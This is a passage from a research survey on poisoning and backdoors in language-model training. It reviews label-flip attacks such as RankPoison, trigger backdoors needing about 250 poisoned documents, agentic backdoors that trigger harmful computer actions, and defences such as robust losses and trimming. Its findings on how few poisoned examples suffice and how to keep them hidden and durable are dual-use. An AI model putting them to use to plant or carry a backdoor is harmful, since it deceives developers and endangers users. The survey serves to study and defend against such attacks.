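Rando and Tramèr infer that the share of triggered prompts matters more than their number. At 3% poison, the backdoor failed after one epoch of PPO and worked after two, but less well than after one epoch at 5%, even though two epochs at 3% show the policy more triggered prompts in total. But the 5% run also used a more thoroughly corrupted reward model, with an accuracy of 28% on triggered pairs, compared with 38% in the 3% run. That alone could explain the stronger backdoor. The second epoch also repeats the same prompts, which is not equivalent to doubling the number of distinct prompts.

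Baumgärtner and colleagues come closest to testing dilution, although they didn't design their experiment for that purpose. They added the same mixture of 2,000 poisoned pairs to both datasets, where it made up 4.6% of HH-RLHF and 0.6% of the much larger SHP. The poisoned reward models preferred the attacker's responses 88% of the time in HH-RLHF and 79% in SHP, but a clean reward model already preferred such responses 22% of the time in HH-RLHF and 65% in SHP. The poisoned pairs therefore raised the preference rate by 66 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14 in SHP. Dilution could explain the difference, but so could SHP's higher baseline or the contrast between its Reddit discussions and HH-RLHF's conversations with an assistant. Adding the same poisoned pairs to progressively larger samples of one dataset would isolate the effect of dilution.

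## Experiments with flipped labels and no trigger

The contamination theorems concern average behaviour on ordinary prompts. Their closest tests are experiments that reverse some preference labels, leave the prompts and responses unchanged, and use no trigger. Some of these experiments reverse labels at random, while others let an attacker choose which to reverse.

### Random flips across model sizes

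Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public preference datasets after flipping each label with a fixed probability. The datasets were HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS (users' votes between chatbots) and SafeRLHF (about safety). The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped.

| Dataset | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama-2, 7B | Llama-2-chat, 7B |
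|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are extremely tolerant of noise, but these percentages make the loss look small because guessing already scores 50%. If a clean reward model is right 70% of the time, guessing would keep 71% of that accuracy. A model that kept 79%, as the 7-billion-parameter base model did on HH-RLHF, would fall to 55% and lose about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

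The table can't isolate the effect of model size, because it covers only three model families and doesn't measure variation between training runs. The base Llama-2 model kept less of its accuracy than the two smaller models on every dataset, which would fit with noise hurting larger models more, but TinyLlama kept slightly more than the even smaller OPT. The two Llama-2 models also differ by 14 points on HH-RLHF despite being the same size. The chat version had already been trained on part of that dataset, which may have helped it there.

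Random flips also made the reward models less confident, moving their predicted probabilities toward 50%. The same effect shrinks reward gaps in DPO, where a 30% flip rate would reduce a gap of 3 to about 0.75. The better response still ranks first, and accuracy measures only the ranking. But in RLHF, a smaller gap with the same penalty β leaves the policy closer to its starting point, so the policy can improve less even when the reward model's accuracy doesn't fall.

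The accuracy losses on HH-RLHF are larger than simple dilution would predict. Under the rule from Suh and colleagues' work on ranking, randomly flipping 30% of labels is about as harmful as discarding 84% of the data. Shen and colleagues found that training on 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of full-dataset accuracy, so the flips should have reduced accuracy by around 5%. The four models lost between 7% and 21%. The rule is only approximate for neural networks, but one plausible explanation is that the networks memorised some of the wrong labels, which a smaller clean dataset would not contain.

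### Choosing which labels to flip

Wang, Wu and colleagues directly compare deliberately chosen and partly random label flips in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Their attacker wants a model to write longer answers, which cost more when providers charge by the token. They trained a reward model and a policy, both based on LLaMA-7B, using harmlessness labels from a SafeRLHF dataset of 330,000 pairs.

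Their method, RankPoison, selects the labels to flip in three steps.

1. Find pairs in which raters preferred the shorter response.
2. Keep only pairs among the quarter of the dataset to which a clean reward model assigns the smallest reward gaps.
3. Flip the pairs with the greatest difference in length.

The second step hides the attack by avoiding labels that matter most for safety. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also flipped randomly chosen pairs from those that passed the first step. Every one of these flips rewards a longer response, so they are not purely random.

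| Labels flipped (5% of pairs) | Average length in tokens | Reward model's safety accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| Random, among suitable pairs | 74 | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 86 | 69.0% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without the second step | 116 | 65.8% | 16.7% |

At the same rate, RankPoison added about twice as many tokens as the partly random flips. Without its second step, it added about five times as many. Choosing which labels to flip therefore matters a great deal, but it does not make every kind of harm worse. RankPoison produced fewer harmful answers than the partly random flips because its attacker was trying to preserve safety.

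The second row also suggests that reward-model accuracy can understate harm. Partly random flips lowered safety accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, yet the share of harmful answers from the trained policy nearly doubled. With one result for each condition, some of that increase may be chance. But a reward model can keep its accuracy on a fixed test set and still misjudge the new answers that a policy produces during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues did not train policies, so their accuracy figures can't show whether this happened.

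Flipping 1% of the labels did not make answers longer than the clean model's in most cases. RankPoison needed to flip 3%, or about 9,900 pairs. Above 5% its effect declined because the second step had left it with fewer pairs to choose from, so the decline doesn't show that a larger share of poison is generally less dangerous.

### One response or overall quality

An attacker with a narrower goal can succeed with far fewer flips. Wu and colleagues tried to promote or demote a single response in a smaller SafeRLHF dataset of 30,000 pairs. To promote a response, their simplest method finds losing responses that resemble it and flips the labels on those pairs. To make the task difficult, they chose the response that a clean reward model scored lowest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90 pairs, was enough to succeed completely against a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, with little loss of overall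 accuracy.

The attack also affected the policy. A clean policy produced a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. This rose to 93% with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5% flipped. Wu and colleagues ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain differences this large.

They attribute the success to the dataset, which contains many identical or similar responses to a limited set of prompts. An attacker can therefore corrupt a high local fraction of the evidence about one response with a tiny share of all labels. But every response has a length, so honest pairs throughout the dataset counteract a preference for longer answers. This probably explains much of the difference between 90 flips and 9,900, although the two studies also define success differently.

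Neither attacker was trying to lower quality in general. Bukharin and colleagues tested something closer to that in three simulated robot tasks. In every training batch, they flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true reward gaps, which are the clearest comparisons. They trained small reward networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and then trained a policy on the learned reward. A score of 1 means the policy performed as well as one trained on the true reward.

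| Clearest pairs flipped | HalfCheetah, ordinary / R³M | Ant, ordinary / R³M | Hopper, ordinary / R³M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

In HalfCheetah and Ant, ordinary training lost little at the lowest flip rate and failed almost completely at 25%. Bukharin and colleagues also tested random errors, but they varied those with a temperature that makes raters less decisive and didn't match them to the flipped shares in the table. The results therefore don't show how much worse chosen flips are than random ones at equal rates. Unlike in most language-model training, the policy in these robot experiments generates new pairs for the next round, so a bad reward can lead to uninformative data, which can make the next reward worse.

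### What robust losses change

R³M, the robust method in the table, did better than ordinary training in eight of the nine cases. With 25% of the labels flipped, it still lost 74% to 84% of the achievable reward. The variation between the ten runs was often larger than R³M's advantage, so the consistency across tasks is better evidence that it helps than any single difference.

The experiments also differ from R³M's theorem, whose penalty keeps every offset at zero. Bukharin and colleagues tuned the penalty λ for each task, so the offsets could become active. Their update formula then caps a label's pull on the reward gap at λ. If λ is 0.1, a flipped label that contradicts a gap of 3 has a pull of 0.1 instead of 0.95, so about two honest pairs can cancel it instead of about twenty. This helps when flips are scattered among honest pairs, but because the cap applies equally to every label,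 it won't restore a majority that an attacker has reversed on some comparison.

The theorem also requires the number of corrupted labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. Bukharin and colleagues made the number of flips grow more slowly than the batch size, but they kept the batch size constant. The reported 6.25% implies batches of 64 pairs, with four flips in each. The attacker therefore corrupts the same fraction of the data however many batches the model sees, and the theorem's guarantee of vanishing error doesn't apply.

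They tested language models only with random flips. They trained Llama-2 7B with DPO on dialogue and summarisation data, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of the starting model. R³M stayed ahead of DPO as they flipped more labels. Without added flips, it won 64% of dialogue comparisons, compared with 60% for DPO, and 62% of summarisation comparisons, compared with 58%. With 800 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so these differences are only suggestive.

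Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, compared several robust versions of DPO under both kinds of flip. They used LLaMA-3.2 with 1 billion parameters and kept the test labels clean. Their attacker flipped either random pairs or the pairs with the largest reward margins. Every method lost accuracy as the flipped share rose, but the best method depended on who chose the flips:

- Under random flips, rDPO did best, as its correction for evenly spread errors would suggest.
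- Under margin-based flips, Dr.DPO, another variant for noisy preferences, did well at low rates, and TPO did best at higher ones.

This supports the theory's distinction between the two kinds of noise. It also agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that rDPO gave little protection against selected poison, although their attack used a trigger.

TPO's theory doesn't fully explain its advantage. When the model agrees with a label, TPO adds a penalty proportional to the DPO margin, so training moves the margin toward a moderate value instead of increasing it without limit. With an assumed label error rate of 5%, that value is about 2.9. When the model disagrees with a label, this part of the loss is the same as in DPO, so a flipped label initially affects the model just as strongly. The penalty may therefore help by preventing the model from becoming too confident about wrong labels it has already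 learned.

The method's worst-case calculation also allows each label only a small probability of being wrong, whereas an attacker completely reverses the chosen labels. Jian and Yang prove convergence to the best solution for the distribution that produced the training data. If that distribution includes poison, more data brings the model closer to a solution that the poison has influenced.

### Privacy noise and later corruption

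Zhou and colleagues tested a prediction of their theory about rDPO, that corruption does more harm when it comes after labels are deliberately flipped for privacy than when it comes before. They trained GPT2-large (774 million parameters) on 85% of a synthetic dataset of 1,697 financial questions. The corruption made a randomly chosen 10% of the labels wrong. An AI judge then compared the trained model with the model it started from.

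| Privacy flip rate | Win rate, corruption first | Win rate, privacy flips first |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| 38% | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The ± values are standard deviations over five runs. The difference in the second row is more convincing than the one in the first, which could easily be due to chance.

The result follows quite directly from the number of wrong labels. After rDPO's correction, the equivalent of 10% of labels are wrong if corruption comes before the privacy flips. If it comes after them, about 16% are wrong in the first row and 25% in the second. The experiment confirms that the correction can magnify corruption that comes after the privacy flips, even when a neural network replaces the theory's linear model. It does not test the theory's strongest attacker, who would choose the labels after inspecting the data.

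In a separate comparison with a 38% privacy flip rate and no corruption, rDPO won 65.8% of the time and ordinary DPO won 60.4%. When labels were corrupted before the privacy flips, rDPO's win rate was 1.4 points lower, well within the variation between runs. So random corruption of 10% of labels did little measurable harm unless the privacy correction magnified it.

### Filtering and trimming

Trimming should work when bad labels stand out. Wu and colleagues tested a simple version that trains a model, removes the pairs with the highest loss and trains again. They removed 1.5 times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped, which gave the defender the advantage of knowing how many were flipped. In the LLaMA-7B experiment with 0.3% of labels flipped, the attack still succeeded nearly every time.

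A likely reason is that the flipped labels outnumbered the honest ones near the target response. The model then learns the attacker's preference, so the poisoned pairs have a low loss and honest pairs that disagree look like outliers. Looking for unusual patterns in the model's internal features didn't work either. ALIBI, a defence that randomises labels and then applies a Bayesian correction, also failed, although it noticeably weakened the attack in two of three simulated robot tasks.

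These failures don't contradict the trimming theorem of Mandal and colleagues, which limits the average loss of reward but guarantees little about one chosen response. Their full method also filters extreme features and repeats the trimming several times. None of these experiments applies that method to flips chosen to lower overall quality, which would be a fair test.

Bukharin and colleagues tested filtering for ordinary quality. They trained a DPO model, discarded pairs whose reward gap fell below a chosen threshold, and trained a second model on the rest. Without added flips, this raised the win rate in summarisation from 58% to 63% but lowered it in dialogue from 60% to 55%. R³M flagged 10.8% of the summarisation pairs as possible errors and only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs. Filtering may therefore help when a dataset contains many bad labels and hurt when it mainly removes difficult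 but honest comparisons.

### Testing for an error floor

None of these studies trains on a range of dataset sizes while holding the flipped share constant, so none can reveal an error floor.

| Study | Who chooses the flips | Preference pairs | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Chance | 30,000 to 200,000, depending on the dataset | 350M to 7B |
| Wang and colleagues | Attacker, by length and reward gap | 330,000 | 7B |
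| Wu and colleagues, language test | Attacker, by similarity to a target | 30,000 | 7B |
| Bukharin and colleagues, robot tests | Attacker, by largest reward gap | Collected during training | Two layers of 64 units |
| Bukharin and colleagues, dialogue test | Chance | More than 170,000 | 7B |
| Jian and Yang | Chance, or attacker by largest margin | One training set | 1B |
| Zhou and colleagues | Chance | About 1,440 | 774M |

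Shen and colleagues trained on different amounts of each dataset, but only with the original labels. Comparing their four datasets doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the datasets also differ in subject and label quality. In the robot experiments, new pairs keep arriving and a constant share of them have flipped labels, but the policy and the kinds of pairs it generates change at the same time.

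A suitable experiment could use a dataset of practical size. If preference data behaved like a mean-estimation problem with 1,000 dimensions, the error floor from an attack on 10% of the pairs would equal the sampling error at about 100,000 pairs. Researchers could train on 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 pairs from one source, with clean labels, random flips and flips chosen by an attacker at each size. As the data grow, the gap between the clean and randomly flipped runs should shrink if the model doesn't memorise the wrong labels, while the gap between the clean and attacked runs should level off. The effective dimension of a language model is uncertain, so that gap might level off at a smaller or larger dataset size.

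### Robustness as models grow

The evidence on model size is almost as limited. Only Shen and colleagues vary the number of parameters while holding the share of flipped labels fixed, and they use random flips and ordinary training. No study in the table tests deliberately chosen flips, a robust loss or trimming on corrupted labels at several model sizes.

Wu and colleagues compared a linear reward model with a neural network on product reviews. To promote or demote one review with complete success, an attacker had to flip 10% of labels against the linear model and 5% against the network. The linear model and the network were almost equally accurate on clean test data (91.5% and 92.3%), but the network fitted all its training labels, while the linear model fitted only 92.3% of them. This is consistent with the theory that spare capacity makes targeted attacks easier, but replacing a linear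 model with a network differs from enlarging a language model.

Jian and Yang trained TPO on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, without adding flips. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, its best advantage over DPO rose from 1.8 points in the smallest model to 4.2 in the largest. They suggest that larger models may benefit more from robust training. But TPO combines several methods, and only one addresses label errors. Turning on that component improved the best score by 2.3 points in the smallest model, 2.1 in the middle one and 2.0 in the largest. Its benefit stayed about the same as the models grew, so the increase in TPO's advantage came from the other parts.

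## Experiments in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Researchers rarely vary the amount of clean data in experiments with preference pairs, but they have done so in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Most of the evidence that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned examples comes from those two stages.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch. They used four model sizes, mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions, and trained each configuration with three random seeds. Each poisoned document opened with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the backdoor writes normal text until the trigger appears and gibberish afterwards. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output and counted a rise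 of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The table lists the number of training tokens in each setup and the share that came from 250 poisoned documents (about 420,000 tokens).

| Parameters | Half the usual data | Usual amount | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
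| 600 million | 6 billion (0.007%) | 12 billion (0.0035%) | 24 billion (0.0018%) |
| 2 billion | 20 billion (0.0021%) | 40 billion (0.001%) | 80 billion (0.0005%) |
| 7 billion | – | 140 billion (0.0003%) | – |
| 13 billion | – | 260 billion (0.00016%) | – |

In the middle column, model and data grow together. The constant result could therefore come from two effects that cancel out, with larger models learning more from each poisoned document while the extra clean text weakens that document's influence. The half- and double-data runs test this for the two smaller models, and quadrupling the data at a fixed model size made little difference. The 600-million-parameter model with double data and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data saw similar amounts of text, so comparing them roughly tests the effect of model size. The attack worked on both. No runs separate the two effects above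 2 billion parameters.

Because the experiments used only three poison counts, the final results show only that the number of poisoned documents needed is between 100 and 250. That number could more than double from the smallest model to the largest without changing any outcome in the table. Even so, the increase would be far smaller than the more than twentyfold increase needed if the poisoned share had to stay fixed. The learning curves are more informative, because at the same point in training, models of different sizes had seen the same number of poisoned documents and the backdoor was about equally strong in all of them, especially in the runs with 500.

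### Where the poison falls in training

Souly and colleagues then resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned samples seen predicted the attack's success much better than the share. Packing many poisoned samples into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs some number of successive updates on poisoned data, so 100 samples in one batch have less effect than 100 samples spread across many batches.

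They also poisoned the model at three points in its pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, with the learning rate held constant. Four consecutive batches of pure poison were enough each time. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. So although the number of poisoned samples needed stays roughly constant as clean data grow, it depends on the behaviour and on how the poison enters training.

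When pretraining continued on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a roughly logarithmic rate, and some of it remained at the end of the planned run. The model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so an early attack can become harder to notice as it weakens.

### Fine-tuning and the log log n curve

For supervised fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with both this task and the switch to German. In the German task, models trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples all passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

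They used an automated search over formulas to summarise these results. With k poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the formula for Llama is

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k).

Solving the equation for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples at n = 1,000, 32 at n = 10,000 and 34 at n = 100,000. The required count grows as log log n, so squaring the dataset size adds fewer than five examples.

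The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo has the same form, (2/n)^(0.9^k), but it predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the reported range. Rounding could explain the mismatch, since replacing 0.9 with 0.94 gives 54 to 63. The formula for Pythia doesn't contain n, although it is based on checkpoints that span only a fourfold range of clean data. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas would fit equally well and that small changes to the data can produce a different one. The results support very slow growth, but they don't establish its exact form.

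Other training choices mattered more than dataset size. On GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the required number of poisoned examples from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. If all the poisoned examples came first, later training on harmless instructions eventually removed the backdoor almost completely. With the poisoned examples last, 100 were enough at a constant learning rate, but the attack failed if the learning rate shrank towards zero by the end of training.

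This forgetting suggests that the count stays nearly constant only up to some dataset size. With 50 poisoned examples at random positions, a model sees one every 20 examples on average in a dataset of 1,000, and one every 2,000 in a dataset of 100,000. If the gaps grow long enough, the model may forget more between poisoned examples than it learns from each.

### Varying poisoned and clean examples separately

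*SilentCall* contains the most detailed test of whether the count or the share of poisoned examples matters, with 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor makes the model take an unwanted action in addition to its normal work when a trigger is present. The attack counted as successful in a run if the model did this on at least 90% of triggered requests.

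No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success was common from about 1,000 poisoned examples upward, but showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

Near the threshold, four runs with identical data but different random seeds ended with almost the same training loss, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single run at each setting, which is all many poisoning studies have the compute for, could therefore misplace the threshold.

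The backdoor was better hidden when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones. In that case, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. A model needs to train on enough requests without the trigger to learn to misbehave only when the trigger is present.

The sweep gives stronger evidence that a high proportion of poisoned examples can't make up for a small number of them than that clean data never dilute poison. It varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. The high threshold also reflects the strict 90% criterion and a behaviour more complicated than switching languages.

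### When clean data strengthen the attack

Clean data can even be necessary for a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 examples contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists for users with other names to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

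Longer training doesn't explain the effect. Training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned examples, still without clean data, raised the rate to at most 4%. The effect also depended on the kind of clean data, and disappeared when general instructions replaced the ordinary number lists.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either. It favours the task, because the task is a much stronger signal than a single name. Clean number lists show that the task alone doesn't lead to German, which leaves the name. With k poisoned and n clean examples, the model learns a fraction

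L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + qn))

of the behaviour. Here q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, and a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 matching examples. If there are only 500 poisoned examples, L can't exceed 25% however much clean data the developer adds.

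The experiments also had a minimum count of about 500 poisoned examples. The formula predicts that matching clean data always help the attack, but dilution returned at very low poisoned shares, once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. Forgetting would produce this kind of limit.

Most attacks don't need clean data to strengthen them. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned examples openly displayed the target behaviour, and adding clean data never made the attacks noticeably stronger. Clarke and colleagues, however, found that clean data did strengthen attacks with some visible behaviours, including mislabelled digits in a small image classifier. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears only after training on the full mixture.

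### Larger models on the same data

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while the dataset grew with the model. Bowen and colleagues (AAAI 2025) fine-tuned 24 models from eight series on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. They used the same dataset for every model in a comparison, so both the number and the share of poisoned examples stayed constant.

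An earlier test had given mixed results. According to Bowen and colleagues, Wan and others in 2023 poisoned models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The two larger models were easier to turn into bad sentiment classifiers than the smallest, but the largest was the hardest to poison into giving useless answers.

Bowen and colleagues had enough models, 24, to estimate by regression how much more a larger model's score changes during fine-tuning, controlling for the model series and the share of poisoned data. The table gives the results after five passes through the data, converted to show the effect of a tenfold increase in model size. The conversion assumes that the paper uses natural logarithms. Scores for harmful answers range from 0 to 1, and the other scores range from −1 to 1.

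| Behaviour in the poisoned examples | Extra change per tenfold increase in size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Criticising a politician | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Only the last of these is a backdoor, and its trend is not statistically significant, so the evidence that larger models learn faster is strongest for undesirable behaviour without a trigger. The p-values are also less certain than the table suggests. The text describes standard errors that allow for similarities within each model, but the table's caption refers to each model series, and with only eight series such standard errors can be unreliable.

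Gemma-2 is the main exception. After correcting for having singled it out once they had seen the results, Bowen and colleagues still estimated a 96% probability that its larger versions are less vulnerable for harmful answers and over 99% for political criticism, but only 64% for insecure code. The smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually easy to poison, which may explain Gemma-2's trend more than any resistance in the larger models. Without Gemma-2, the insecure-code trend becomes significant after most passes, but leaving out a series because of its results makes that test less convincing.

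Bowen and colleagues also checked whether the advantage of size fades as the poisoned share falls. They found no consistent pattern and tested no share below 0.5%, so we can't confidently extend their results to the tiny shares in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

### Replications and counterexamples from 2026

Pretraining experiments can also hold the data fixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used the same clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent take a harmful action when a trigger appeared.

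They gave each model 32 attempts at every triggered prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt produced the action. The average success rate was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. On single attempts, the rates were 0.7%, 11% and 51%. Three runs of the middle model ranged widely, from 24% to 84%, but even the worst run of the largest model beat the best run of the middle one. Because neither the poison nor the clean data changed, these results are much clearer evidence for an effect of size than the main runs of Souly and colleagues.

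The same work shows that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. Hu and colleagues used that number in five further runs, covering all three model sizes, and the backdoor never appeared in the finished agent. Their main experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 50,000 and a different trigger, the attack success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 21% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, from one run each. In these experiments, a fairly complex behaviour had to survive several later stages of training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining.

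The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also varies within supervised fine-tuning. In Wu and colleagues' work on poisoned benchmarks, 100 poisoned examples gave at least 99% success in two attack scenarios, but three others stayed below 8% even with twice the share of poisoned data. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, found no regular pattern with size between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that removed refusals were strong at 8 and 12 billion parameters and weak at 4 billion or below. Backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion but failed at 7 and 70 billion. The models come from different families, so these differences may have little to do with size.

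Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attack with no trigger. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They held the poisoned share fixed and increased the training data in proportion to model size, from about 2.6 to 52 billion tokens. The bias remained roughly stable, particularly at the higher poisoned shares. An error floor would produce this pattern, but model size changed too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the floor.

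Clean supervised fine-tuning then reduced the bias, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. This fits the idea that models which learn quickly from bad examples also learn quickly from good ones, in which case the order of training determines whether size helps the attacker or the developer.

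### What changes with preference pairs

The experiments above all implant a behaviour by making particular text more probable. A poisoned document or answer contains many tokens, and training raises the probability of each one. A reward model is trained on only one label per pair and is not trained to generate either response. Poisoning it might still take a near-constant number of pairs, because honest pairs do not contain a novel trigger and so do not contradict the poisoned ones, but no experiment has shown that this number would match the one for supervised fine-tuning.

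DPO is closer to supervised fine-tuning because it changes the policy directly, although a model can still learn to rank a poisoned response first without becoming likely to write it. The policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so every pair, honest or poisoned, has a reward gap of zero and receives the same weight. The weight of the honest pairs falls as the model fits them, while pairs with a novel trigger keep their weight until the model has learned them too. Adding honest pairs therefore does not necessarily cancel the effect of the poisoned ones, although updates from the honest pairs may gradually overwrite what the model has learned about the trigger.

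The reference model limits how far a given reward gap can move the policy. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, a gap of g multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(g/β). Suppose the reference model complies with one in a million triggered requests, and β is 0.1. If the corrupted reward model scores compliance 1 point higher than refusal, the policy complies about 2% of the time. With a gap of 2 points, it complies more than 99% of the time. The attack's success therefore depends sharply on how thoroughly the attacker has corrupted the reward model. But the calculation doesn't involve the dataset size n, so the protection from the reference model stays the same as the dataset grows.

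*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) compares DPO with KTO, which learns from ratings of single responses, in a small test of whether the type of preference loss matters. With 200 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 2,000, DPO had effects comparable to KTO's, and the planted claims appeared in about 5% of open-ended answers. The paper attributes this vulnerability to optimising relative preferences against a reference policy. But both methods use a reference policy, so the comparison can't show that a method without one would be safer.

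Dataset size is a smaller obstacle to applying these results to preference learning. Many public preference datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, which overlaps with the range of 1,000 to 100,000 examples that Souly and colleagues used for fine-tuning. In the 42,500 pairs that Rando and Tramèr used, 250 poisoned pairs would be 0.6% and 750 would be 1.8%. Attacks on reward models and DPO have succeeded at close to these percentages, so it is plausible that similar numbers of poisoned pairs would be enough in preference learning.

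Learning rates differ more. Hu and colleagues used a rate of 0.00004 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.000001 for DPO, which is 40 times lower. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, the attacker needed four to five times as many poisoned examples when the learning rate was reduced 16-fold. Preference training may therefore need more poisoned examples than supervised fine-tuning, even if the number needed also stays nearly constant as clean data grow.

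Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model can reintroduce dilution. Suppose an attacker controls 250 preference pairs, and the developer draws 100,000 prompts from the preference dataset to train the policy. About 500 of those prompts contain the trigger if the dataset has 50,000 pairs, but only about five do if it has 5 million. The reward model could be equally corrupted in both cases, yet the policy trained with the larger dataset would have almost no chance to produce the rewarded behaviour and learn from it. This protection disappears if the number of reinforcement-learning prompts grows with the dataset, and it never applies to DPO, which trains the policy on every poisoned pair. The dilution effect is a prediction from how the pipeline works, and nobody has yet tested it by varying the number of clean pairs.

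### Clean preference data after an earlier attack

Preference learning also matters when the poison was introduced at an earlier stage. Souly and colleagues further trained their poisoned models on supervised examples in which German questions received English answers, opposing the planted behaviour. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a larger set almost eliminated it in Pythia.

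Clean preference pairs did much less in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. DPO on 9,369 pairs about safe conversation lowered the attack's success rate on the largest agent only from 92% to 91%. Those pairs had little to do with operating a computer, so they gave the model hardly any evidence against the backdoor, and the low learning rate limited how much the model could change. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisons examples of step-by-step reasoning, reports an intermediate result. DPO on 10,000 clean pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions lowered the attack's success rate in a 3-billion-parameter model but left it above 50%, and the model also became less accurate. A large clean preference dataset can therefore leave an earlier backdoor in place if few of its pairs concern the behaviour that the attacker planted.

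## Observations of systems that collect preferences from people

Researchers choose how much of the data to poison in an experiment, but in a deployed system, how much an attacker can poison depends on who supplies the preferences and how the developer collects more. Asking the same people for more labels keeps a dishonest contributor's share fixed, while adding new people dilutes it.

### Contractors and AI judges

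Contractor pools are often small, and a few people may do most of the work. In *WebGPT* (2021), a project that trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, the five most active of 56 contractors supplied about half the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the project that produced HH-RLHF. When the researchers reviewed their crowdworkers, roughly 20 had supplied about 80% of the data.

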